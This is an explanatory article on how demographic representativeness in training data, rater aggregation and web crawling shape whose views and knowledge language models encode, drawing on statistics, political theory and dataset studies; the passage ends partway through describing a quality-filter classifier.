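# How demographic representativeness in training data shapes whose knowledge AI systems encode

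## What a representative dataset is, and why one may still favour the majority

In machine learning, demographic representativeness is how closely the people who contributed to a dataset match a chosen population, such as the adults of a country or the users of a product. Researchers, companies and lawmakers ask for it because AI systems learn from what people write, photograph and judge, and a system that learned mostly from one group often works less well for everyone else. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) mentions image classifiers that misread photographs of bridegrooms from Pakistan more often than those of bridegrooms from the United States. Earlier researchers linked this to the narrow geographic range of the training images.

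Better-matched data is the obvious remedy for a fault like that, but it helps less with a different problem. A dataset can include each group in proportion to its share of the population and still produce a model that mostly gives the majority's answers, because of what happens to people's contributions after collection.

Those contributions enter a language model at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In labelling, raters (people a developer pays or recruits, also called annotators) label examples, such as by marking a comment "toxic", and a model learns to reproduce the labels. In preference tuning, raters compare model answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. This training often uses a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score answers by how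 much people would like them.

### Meanings of "representative"

Statisticians and political theorists have argued over the word "representative" for more than a century. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace both arguments in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-designed partial count could stand in for a full census, promising an "approximate miniature" of the population. One critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

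Statisticians then disagreed about how to make the miniature. Some wanted random selection, in which everyone has nearly the same chance of entering the sample. Others wanted to match the sample to census figures such as occupation and district. A random sample can be lopsided by chance, and a matched sample is only certain to match the population on the variables somebody checked. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In his view, a method could be representative even if it produced a lopsided sample by selecting some people far more often than others, as long as the chances of selection were known and the analysis corrected for them.

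Outside technical statistics, "representative" often means typical, and people's views of what is typical can depend a good deal on what they wish were true. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They left Black residents out of their results, even when reporting how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth.

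The word "representative" has an older use in politics, where the theorist Hanna Pitkin tied it to likeness, meaning that a representative stands for other people by resembling them. Other ideas of representation rest on a voice in the decision, expertise, or authority that voters grant and can take back. Chasalow and Levy show how these ideas compete in a case from American farming. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, whom it valued because they were better than other farmers at judging their own and their neighbours' harvests. The reports proved inaccurate, so in the 1920s the department began to ask farmers only about their own land, and it eventually adopted probability sampling. But the randomly selected farmers had no lasting relationship with the department, and the figures now served government planning more than farmers. Similarly,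 a group can make up the right share of a training dataset and still have no say in what a developer does with it.

### Proportional and coverage samples

For training data, two of these meanings matter most. In a proportional sample, which is Kiaer's miniature, each group has the same share as in the population. A coverage sample includes enough of every group to learn from, regardless of the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 1 per cent of a country, a proportional sample of 1,000 people contains about ten of its members, while a coverage sample of the same size might contain 200.

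People who call for data that "match the population" want a proportional dataset, but dataset builders more often describe their work in terms of coverage. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Of these, 66 used the language of coverage and 15 described the data as a miniature of the population. Much of the coverage is of things such as mosquito species, garment designs or street scenes rather than people.

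Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared proportional and coverage samples using survey records for 195,665 working Californians, of whom 62.2 per cent were White and 0.9 per cent Native American. They fitted simple models to predict income from age, schooling, hours of work and similar facts. One model was trained on a proportional sample of 31,306 people, and another on a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. The proportional sample gave a lower average error (a mean squared error on the logarithm of income of 0.7915, against 0.8321) but a wider gap in predicted income between White and Native American people (0.2401 against 0.1637, where 0 means no difference). Training on all 156,532 people available, five times as many in the same proportions, narrowed the gap only slightly, to 0.2286.

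Because actual incomes may differ between the groups, a narrower gap in predicted incomes does not prove that predictions are more accurate for Native American people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard therefore computed a second gap that allows for actual income, and the coverage sample also narrowed this gap, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. However, the result depends on how one seeks coverage. A method that chose people to be as different from one another as possible reduced the gap in predicted incomes only to 0.2144.

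The ranking on average error also reversed outside California, where the coverage model did better in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, makes a strong version of the general point, that a perfect sample of one population establishes nothing about how a model will perform on another. It also lists another sense of "representative", common in epidemiology, in which a sample is representative only to the extent that it suits the question at hand.

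The EU's AI Act also requires data sets for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. This meaning of "representative" is closer to the epidemiologists' sense than to the miniature. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the requirement's starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers.

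### Three concepts of diversity

A call for "diverse" data is no clearer than a call for representative data. Drawing on earlier work in the philosophy of science, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga separate three concepts of diversity that people often confuse. Under the egalitarian concept, a group is most diverse when every category is equally present. Under the representative concept, a group is more diverse the more closely it matches a reference population. Under the normic concept, a group is more diverse the more its members differ from the category that has traditionally dominated, or the more it includes people whom that category has excluded.

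Their example is a population in which the dominant ethnic group makes up 40 per cent and three others make up 20 per cent each. One of the smaller groups has a history of exclusion. They imagine three panels. The balanced panel has a quarter of its members from each group. The dominant-heavy panel has 60 per cent from the dominant group and nobody from the excluded group. The excluded-heavy panel has 60 per cent from the excluded group and nobody from the dominant group. One simple measure for each concept gives these results, with a proportional panel added for comparison.

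| Panel | Shares (dominant, two others, excluded) | Egalitarian: effective number of groups | Representative: members to swap to match the population | Normic: members outside the dominant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 3.6 | 0% | 60% |
| Balanced | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 | 15% | 75% |
| Dominant-heavy | 60, 20, 20, 0 | 2.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Excluded-heavy | 0, 20, 20, 60 | 2.3 | 40% | 100% |

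(The effective number of groups is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so four equal groups score 4.)

The egalitarian measure scores the dominant-heavy and excluded-heavy panels the same because it ignores which group is which. The representative measure ranks the dominant-heavy panel above the excluded-heavy one. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga write that the excluded-heavy panel might seem more diverse in the representative sense, but their own percentages indicate the opposite. The normic measure ranks the excluded-heavy panel first and the proportional panel third.

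None of the three suits every purpose. There is reason for the people at a town meeting in a representative democracy to mirror the town, but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that a meeting about using an algorithm to predict reoffending in the United States should over-represent Black, Latinx and Indigenous people, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. Similarly, they argue that if training data includes a small ethnic group only in proportion to its share of the population, the model can perform worse for its members. Anyone who assumes that "diverse" means "proportional" will mistake this for an inevitable conflict between diversity and fairness.

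### The argument that matching data can favour the majority

The argument runs as follows.

1. A proportional sample gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Where groups disagree, or know different things, many steps in building a model combine people's contributions by rules that favour the larger share.
3. A model usually gives one default answer, which is what users get when they have not told it who they are or whose view they want.
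4. So the default answer tends to be the majority viewpoint, even when the data match the population.

The majority viewpoint on a question is the belief, judgement or preference that the largest share of the relevant population holds, even if that share is less than half.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, defend a closely related view. They describe "perspectival homogenization", in which some part of the development process excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. This can happen within a single system, so the concern differs from the familiar worry that everyone will end up using the same few models. Which view is the majority's depends on who is in the rater pool, so two content filters whose developers recruited raters in different countries could each reflect a majority's blind spots and still make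 quite different mistakes.

A group that is a fifth of the population supplies a fifth of the contributors to a proportional sample, but its influence on the result depends on how the contributions are combined. Suppose 80 of 100 raters call a post harmless and 20 call it abusive. A majority vote records "harmless" and discards the 20 dissenting ratings. An average records 0.2 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (abusive), which preserves the minority's share until someone applies a cut-off of one half to turn the score into a yes or no. A model that had learned this split perfectly would answer "abusive" one time in five if it picked its answers at random in those proportions, but never if it always gave its most probable answer.

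The rest of the argument needs evidence that groups differ on the questions people ask models, that developers use rules of this kind, and that models settle on one answer. It also depends on how views align across groups. In the population of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, the three smaller groups may agree with one another against the largest, in which case a majority vote favours them. The argument is strongest for a small group whose view few outsiders share.

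*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output variety, reports that models disproportionately converge on majority populations when a prompt leaves the details open. This supports the premise that models settle on a default answer, but it does not show that proportional data would produce the same convergence, because the review also notes that some identities missing from the outputs, such as transgender identities, are often missing from the training data.

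*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to a clean test. Its researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they held a minority opinion. Language models then summarised the opinions. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. Missing data cannot explain the gap, since the models were given the minority's opinions. However, the study covered only two questions, and summarising opinions is different from training on them. A short summary also has to leave something out, although it need not leave out more of the minority's views than of other people's.

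Proportional sampling leaves little data for checking how well a model works for minority groups. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) tested a method that uses raters' demographic details to model their differing opinions, and found no significant difference in performance between majority and minority groups. This result is tentative, according to the paper. Minority groups were a small part of the rater pool and each rater labelled only about 20 items, so there was very little minority data to test on.

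### A different complaint from unrepresentative data

Critics of AI datasets usually object that the contributors do not match the population. Chasalow and Levy point out that the phrase "representation bias" covers both this fault and the poorer results that small groups can get even when their share of the sample matches their share of the population. Comparing the contributors with a census can reveal the first fault. To check whether the rule for using the contributions favours the majority, researchers can keep the same contributions and change the rule, for instance by training on all the raters' answers instead of only the majority's, and see whether the model's answers change.

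They also need different repairs. Recruiting more contributors until each group's share matches the population fully corrects a collection fault, but it doesn't change how a majority vote works. A coverage sample may help a small group, but it no longer matches the population. A developer can also keep the sample as it is and change how the contributions are combined.

Real systems tend to have both faults. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that developers often recruit too few of the people whose perspectives are most pertinent and then discard much of the disagreement that remains. A finding that a deployed model mainly reflects the majority's perspectives is therefore weak evidence about the effect of proportional data. Studies that hold the data fixed, or that start from a pool whose make-up is known, provide stronger evidence.

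### Facts, judgements and preferences

Favouring the majority is sometimes justified. It depends on whether people disagree about facts, judgements or preferences, because a majority has a different claim to authority over each.

On a question of fact, such as whether two medicines are safe together, the number of people who believe something is at best evidence that it is true. Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the conclusion many AI researchers draw, that disagreement about facts is noise to average away. Experts who label clinical data often disagree in informative ways, and people searching for a system's weaknesses do better when they know different things. But Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that where the evidence is robust, a panel that gave every view among experts an equal place would over-represent unfounded outliers, and a proportional panel would do better. A minority's claim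 to be heard on a question of fact therefore depends on what its members know. A model can also miss facts that nobody disputes. If only the people of one district know what a local word means, the majority has no rival belief about it, but the knowledge can still be too rare in the data for a model to learn.

Judgements apply a standard to a case, as when a rater decides whether a comment is abusive. The majority is only a partial authority on these. Most readers' understanding of a word is good evidence of its ordinary meaning, but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe how this evidence can fail for hate speech in Spanish, where terms vary widely between countries. An annotator from the right region may be the best judge of a regional term, which is a reason to sample annotators by dialect. Most speakers everywhere miss other slurs, and the people targeted may recognise them more reliably,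 more because of their experience and reflection on it than because they belong to the group. For those cases Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest a normic panel.

A person's preference for short answers is not wrong just because most people prefer long ones. There is still a practical reason to favour the majority when a product can have only one setting, since the most popular choice suits the most people. That reason no longer applies when users can tell the model what they want, or when the model can give different people different answers.

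## Why matching demographics does not match viewpoints

A developer who recruits the right share of women, pensioners or rural residents may still not collect the right share of opinions. One member often can't represent a group's view, because members disagree with one another and because the categories on a recruitment form may have little to do with the question. When a group is small, the few members who end up in the sample may also be atypical.

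Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss public policy, offer a fairly direct test because organisers already use demographic quotas to choose members. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated selecting panels from 1,151 UK survey respondents, whom they treated as a pool of volunteers. Panels that met demographic quotas matched the pool's range of concern about climate change no better than random panels did, and adding quotas for party support helped little. Quotas on climate concern itself produced a much closer match.

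A random panel already matches its pool on average, so the quota panels did not necessarily match theirs badly. But the quotas did not improve the match on opinions they left out, and that matters most when the pool is skewed. If most volunteers worry about climate change, an organiser can match every census category and still seat few sceptics.

Survey respondents chose which of two imaginary people would better represent them in an assembly on climate change. Agreement about climate affected their choices more than any demographic attribute did, and when the profiles also showed party support, party mattered most.

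### How much of a judgement demographics explain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide a person's judgement of a text into three parts:

judgement = item baseline + demographic deviation + individual residual

The baseline is how a broad pool of people would judge the text. The deviation is how far people with the rater's demographic profile tend to differ from the baseline on that text. The residual is whatever the profile leaves unexplained, and it averages zero across people with the same profile.

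*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 59 per cent called the exchange unsafe, including 70 per cent of the Black raters and 36 per cent of the White raters. If 1 means "unsafe" and race is the only attribute in the profile, the baseline is 0.59, the deviation is +0.11 for Black raters and −0.23 for White raters, and the residual is 0.30 for a Black rater who called the exchange unsafe and −0.70 for one who did not. Although the gap between the groups is large, a developer who recruited one of these Black raters at random to supply "the Black view" would have had about a three in ten chance of getting someone who did not call the exchange unsafe.

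Wang and colleagues measured the size of such deviations in three datasets in which several people rated each item. The raters reported attributes such as gender, age, race and education, or, in D3CODE, their country and socio-economic status. The researchers then calculated the share of the disagreement about the same item that each attribute explained.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Average raters per item | Most that any one attribute explained |
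|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 81.0 | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of online comments | 32.6 | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 8.7 | 2.6% |

No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63 and 71 per cent.

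Groups can differ a good deal on average even when group membership explains little of the variance in answers and is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. If 62.5 per cent of one group and 37.5 per cent of another group of equal size call a post offensive, the gap is 25 points, but group membership explains only 6.25 per cent of the variance. (For two equal groups whose combined vote is evenly split, the share explained is the square of the gap, here 0.25² = 0.0625.) Someone who guessed a stranger's answer from their group would be right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

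The share of variance attributed to demographics also depends on which variation the researchers count. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels, found that 92 per cent of the variance lay between tweets, since some tweets are far more sexist than others. That left only 8 per cent for demographics and everything else, even though the odds of a "sexist" label were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters. Wang and colleagues' figures exclude differences between items, so they are more useful for judging whose view a rater supplies.

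Homan and colleagues report a much higher figure, about 28 per cent, for a model with race, gender, age and education. However, that model also included the phase of data collection, and the conversations people rated differed between phases. A simpler model, based only on who gave each rating and which conversation it was for, explained 58.8 per cent of the variance. Adding demographics and phase raised this to 60.4 per cent.

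Information about people's values seems to be a better guide to their judgements than demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short written descriptions of a rater's values contained more usable information about the rater's judgements than demographics did. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because language models wrote them from examples of the rater's own judgements. But even a fuller description of a person can leave most of the variation unexplained. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a statistical model that could use both demographic and psychological traits explained only 6.9 per cent of the variance in ratings of harm.

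### What averaging recovers

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individuals' views from group averages. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict whether an individual will label a comment as toxic. The model had a separate component for each of 5,002 raters. The researchers added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also shuffled raters among the groups at random.

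Using the real groups did not significantly improve on either the original model or the shuffled groups. For women, the average score (an accuracy measure out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. But the test was demanding because the model had already learned from each rater's own labels, so group membership could help only by adding information those labels lacked.

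Wang and colleagues reply that studies of individual predictions understate what demographics can contribute. When a model predicts the average judgement of n people, its expected squared error is the error in its estimate of the baseline and deviations, plus σ²/n, where σ² is the residual variance. Averaging over 100 people therefore cuts the σ²/n term to a hundredth of its value for one person, but leaves any systematic difference between groups the same size.

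If a researcher picks one person from each of the two imaginary groups, only the person from the more easily offended group will object in 39 per cent of cases, only the other person will object in 14 per cent, and the two will agree in 47 per cent. If the researcher picks 100 people from each group, the observed gap will usually be within about 13 points of the true 25-point gap, so its direction is almost certain to be right.

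The formula assumes that the residuals are independent. If many raters come from the same online forum and share its habits of judgement, their residuals will be correlated, and averaging will remove less of the variation than the formula predicts.

Wang and colleagues also found this pattern in language models. Giving nine models the rater's demographic profile raised their accuracy on individual judgements only from 0.587 to 0.589. But the squared error in the predicted share of raters who found a post offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.132, and to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about how the profile might matter.

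Part of this improvement may come from any information that makes a model's answers vary, whether or not it describes the rater. A model that sees only the post and always gives its most probable answer gives the same answer for every rater, so it predicts a share of either 0 or 1. Varied answers could bring that prediction closer to the truth. In a more demanding test, models had to predict when a group would react to a particular post differently than usual. Models that reasoned about the profile beat chance, but by less than four percentage points.

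*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) takes a position between the two papers. In its tests on hate speech, demographic information helped mainly when people disagreed about a text and the model's prediction from the words alone was uncertain. It also helped more when training data was plentiful and when the test raters were demographically similar to the training raters.

Averaging makes demographic data more useful for estimating a group's average view. It does not help estimate the views of members who disagree with that average, and a representative dataset is supposed to contain those views too.

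Group patterns can also change when a developer replaces one set of raters with another that has the same demographics. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, split D3CODE's 4,309 raters at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both. For example, raters from Egypt responded distinctively to abusive words in one half but not detectably in the other. Some of this instability is probably statistical, since halving a dataset makes weak effects harder to detect. Still, the only trait that mattered by itself in both halves was how much importance a rater placed on protecting vulnerable people from harm, a moral attitude that would not appear on a census form.

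### Quotas on single attributes and on combinations

Many demographic differences appear only when researchers look at two attributes together. Across all 1,340 conversations in Homan and colleagues' data, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on safety ratings by itself, but the two in combination did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give an answer other than "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to answer "unsafe". In a hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while the reverse was true of liberals. A comparison of age groups that ignored politics could miss both differences.

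Quotas usually cover one attribute at a time. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes typical quotas for an assembly of 100 people: exactly 50 members must be women, and between 20 and 23 must have a college degree. A panel can meet every such quota and still leave out a whole combination of attributes, such as women with college degrees.

Suppose half of a population are women, a fifth of each sex are under 30, and an organiser sets quotas for sex and for age. The panel below meets all the quotas. The numbers in brackets are for a panel that also matches the population on combinations of sex and age.

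| | Under 30 | 30 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 (10) | 50 (40) | 50 (50) |
| Men | 20 (10) | 30 (40) | 50 (50) |
| Total | 20 (20) | 80 (80) | 100 (100) |

A panel can meet its quotas for age and gender and still include no young women. This would be unlikely if everyone were equally willing to take part, but it becomes more likely if few young women volunteer, because the organiser can fill the quota for young people with men and the quota for women with older women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that the procedures in use at the time could give everyone with a certain combination of attributes a very low chance of selection.

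The obvious solution, a quota for every combination of attributes, is impractical because the number of combinations grows too fast. Six attributes with three categories each produce 3⁶, or 729, combinations, which *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) points out is far more than the number of seats on a typical panel. The paper suggests that permanent assemblies could represent small groups in turn over a series of panels.

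De Azevedo and Gölz instead choose at random among all the panels that meet the quotas. In tests on real assembly lotteries, this tended to produce more varied combinations than a widely used family of methods that tries to equalise each volunteer's chance of selection. They also tested leaving out the quotas for one category, such as age. For a fair number of the omitted quotas, the older methods had no chance of producing a panel that met them, because those methods choose among only a few panels. Random choice among all valid panels makes attributes without quotas more likely to be represented, but cannot guarantee it.

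A training dataset can hold far more people than an assembly, so it can include more combinations, but each item often has very few raters. Most of the comments in Orlikowski and colleagues' data had five ratings. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the raters and the developer assigns comments at random, about 95 per cent of comments will have no rater from that group. Maurer and colleagues likewise note that the raters in their datasets may reflect the target population as a whole, but many items will have raters only from demographic majorities. A group can therefore be missing from an item's ratings before anyone combines them, by majority vote or any other rule.

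### Small groups in a proportional sample

If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include 10 of its members on average, but the number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 17. A random pool of 100 raters has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the group.

Ten people are too few to show what a group thinks. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the number of people, as in Wang and colleagues' σ²/n. For a view that half the sample holds, this is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and 31 points with 10. So if five of the ten members call a comment abusive, the true figure for their group could be from about 19 to 81 per cent. Averaging reveals group differences only when the sample contains enough members of the group.

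A proportional sample has to be large to include enough members of a small group. To reduce the margin of error to 10 points for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, a developer needs about 100 of its members and therefore about 10,000 people in all. A margin of 3 points takes about 1,000 members and therefore about 100,000 people. A coverage sample can reach either target by recruiting the 100 or 1,000 members directly.

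The same problem occurs in real datasets. Only 23 of Orlikowski and colleagues' 5,002 raters were non-binary. The models' accuracy scores for this group had a standard deviation of 6 to 7.5 points across tests, compared with about half a point for men, so the researchers could hardly have detected a moderate benefit for non-binary raters.

Researchers often merge categories that have few people, which creates groups whose members may not share a view. Homan and colleagues had ten raters in an Indigenous category that covered American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. They found that education affected this group's ratings in a distinctive way, but ten people from such different backgrounds are weak evidence for that. Their "Other" category combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with one who chose "other" and two who preferred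 not to say. It was the only racial or ethnic category that stood out by itself from White raters. This result is hard to interpret because the category's members had little in common.

Recruiting more people reduces only the random part of the error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each. In March 2021 they overestimated vaccination rates in US states by 16 and 9 percentage points. The large samples gave small published margins of error, which made the wrong estimates look precise. The same could happen to a developer who recruits 1,000 members of a small group through a single website. The margin of error would be about 3 points, but it would apply only to members of the group who use that website.

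### Standpoints and group membership

Some people call for diverse data because they want to include people who understand a problem from living with it, rather than to find out what the members of a group think. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that demographic matching is an unreliable way to include them, because belonging to a group is not the same as having a standpoint.

The term "standpoint" comes from feminist philosophy. A standpoint is a set of resources for understanding an issue, such as concepts, habits of attention and ways of judging evidence. People achieve a standpoint by reflecting critically with others on the oppression a group faces and by resisting that oppression. One such concept is "misogynoir", which names hatred directed specifically at Black women. A rater who knows the concept may notice a pattern in comments that another rater would see as unrelated insults.

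In this account, what people are in a position to know depends partly on their history and social situation, so members of a marginalised group are more likely than others to develop the relevant standpoint. But developing a standpoint takes work, and a member who has never had the chance to do that work may not have one. An outsider can acquire one only by joining members of the group in thinking about their circumstances.

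Fazelpour and Fleisher hold that adding members of a group need not add the relevant expertise. Suppose the raters for a hate speech dataset keep missing coded insults against a minority, and the developer doubles the number of raters from that minority. If the new raters have had no more chance than the old ones to learn how the insults work, they will miss the insults too. The developer may also become falsely confident that the problem is solved. Fazelpour and Fleisher also consider it a mistake to treat every member of a group as an expert on every form of oppression the group faces.

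Group membership still matters. If members are more likely than other people to have a standpoint, recruiting more of them will tend to bring in more people who have it, though how many more depends on how common it is within the group. Ordinary recruitment may be enough to find people who recognise a slur that nearly every member has heard. But a developer could recruit hundreds of members and find few who understand the coded language of an extremist movement, because recognising it takes specialist knowledge.

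Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have thought about the issue in depth. But these people are not a random sample of the group and may disagree with most of it. Their judgements could help a developer recognise a harm, but would be a poor estimate of what the group's members think on average.

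A developer who wants both kinds of information therefore needs to recruit for both and record where each rater came from. Demographic forms cannot identify people with relevant expertise. Fazelpour and Fleisher also suggest asking raters to explain their labels, which would give the developer some evidence of what each rater knows.

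## Whose writing reaches the training set

Developers gather most pretraining text from the web, where they sample documents rather than people. Someone who has published a thousand pages can count a thousand times as much as someone who has published one, and someone who has published nothing doesn't count at all. Developers can ask the raters they recruit who they are, but they don't recruit the people who write pretraining text.

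Most of the authors are also unknown. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. They classified about three-quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations, which have no age or gender. For most of the 2.6 million individuals, they could find an occupation or other social role, such as "teacher" or "atheist". They did not try to record race or gender, because fewer people state these and guessing would mislabel some of them. Neyman's correction for a lopsided sample requires each person's chance of selection, which nobody knows for authors on the web. A developer could therefore rarely draw a proportional sample of authors.

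Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation whose archive of web pages supplies at least part of most developers' pretraining text. Skrenta (2026), writing for the organisation in *Q2 2026 Update*, says its dataset should be "representative of the open web". Even a perfectly representative sample of the web would still give the most space to the people who publish the most.

### From a fifth of the people to a twentieth of the text

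Before a model can learn what someone knows, somebody has to write it down and publish it online, a crawler has to fetch the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Differences between groups compound across these stages.

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 80 belong to a larger group and 20 to a smaller one. Each member of the larger group publishes three texts, and each member of the smaller group publishes one. A crawler fetches every text, and the developer's filter keeps 60 per cent of the larger group's texts and 40 per cent of the smaller group's.

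| | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Texts published | 240 | 20 | 7.7% |
| Texts the filter keeps | 144 | 8 | 5.3% |

The gap in publishing matters more here than the filter. It raises the larger group's lead from 4:1 to 12:1, and the filter then raises it to 18:1. A developer who audited only the filter would miss most of the smaller group's loss.

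The developer could restore the smaller group's 20 per cent by counting each of its eight remaining texts 4.5 times during training. The group would still be a minority, and the extra weight wouldn't bring back the 12 texts that the filter removed. The remaining texts are the ones that best suit the filter, so they may not represent how the group usually writes. The developer would also need to know which group wrote each text.

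*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers build these models, reports that an active minority of users, disproportionately Western, educated and rich, produces most web content. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public copy of an OpenAI dataset of pages popular on the discussion site Reddit. One per cent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the most common domains were large British and American news outlets.

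### What crawlers fetch

A crawler finds pages by following links from pages it already has. For some of its earlier crawls, Common Crawl started at the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, followed links up to six steps deep, and added pages in 130 less-represented languages. This method can easily miss a site that few others link to.

Common Crawl's statistics give a rough idea of where its pages come from. In 2026, 29.7 per cent of pages had identifiably European addresses, such as those ending in .de or .pl, and 0.61 per cent had identifiably African ones. Africa has about twice Europe's population, so this is roughly a hundred times as many pages per person in Europe as in Africa. The true gap could be quite different, because another 45 per cent of pages had .com or .net addresses, which do not indicate a continent.

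Language shares are more informative, but they also have gaps, because the software Common Crawl uses to label pages recognises only 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report compiled automatically by the company's software, compares Common Crawl's figures for an August 2026 crawl with numbers of native speakers. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8 per cent of the world's people, but is the main language of 0.0127 per cent of pages. Amharic has about 35 million, or 0.4 per cent, and is the main language of 0.0046 per cent of pages. Relative to their numbers of native speakers, Gujarati is under-represented about 60-fold and Amharic about 90-fold.

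The 1.7 billion in the title is the estimated number of native speakers of the 122 languages that Common Crawl's software recognises but that each make up under 0.1 per cent of pages. The figure is rough because Keenable's software found sources for the speaker numbers of only seven of these languages. Language shares also understate how much some of these people publish. Many Gujarati speakers, for example, write online in Hindi or English.

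English's share of the web is disputed. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 22 per cent of pages on a million of the most visited sites. OBDILCI argues that earlier methods favoured English because they handled multilingual sites badly. If OBDILCI is right, English's share of the web is not far above the share of the world's people who speak it, which is a little under a fifth including second-language speakers. Amharic would still be nearly absent from the web.

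Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always favoured English and asked speakers of other languages to send it web addresses. By September 2025, according to its engineer Thom Vaughan, 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead a crawler to many more pages, but 4,700 is tiny compared with the crawl's 60 million starting points.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

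Better web crawling cannot collect what people know only from speech. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026) gives an example from the foundation's Goalkeepers report. In it, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, and a model trained on unrepresentative language data translates her words literally, as having "thrown away water".

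A local midwife would know what she meant. But if hardly anyone has written the phrase down in that sense, there is no page for a crawler to fetch. More web pages by Malawian authors would help only if some of the pages used the phrase in a context that made its meaning clear. Recording speakers, or asking them what the phrase means, would be more reliable. But a developer would first have to know that something is missing, which is difficult for someone who does not speak the language.

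### How a quality filter chooses text

Much of what a crawler collects is boilerplate, computer code or pornography, so developers use a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects text for pretraining. Simple rules might drop pages that are very short, repetitive or lacking common words such as "the". A classifier scores each page, and developers drop the low-scoring pages or sample fewer of them.

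OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, was a classifier that compared pages with reference texts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They took 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and the pages popular on Reddit as examples of high quality, and the same amount of random web text as examples of low quality. The classifier learned a weight for each word or short sequence of words, positive if it was more typical of the reference texts and negative if it was more typical of the random pages. It scores a new document as

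P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

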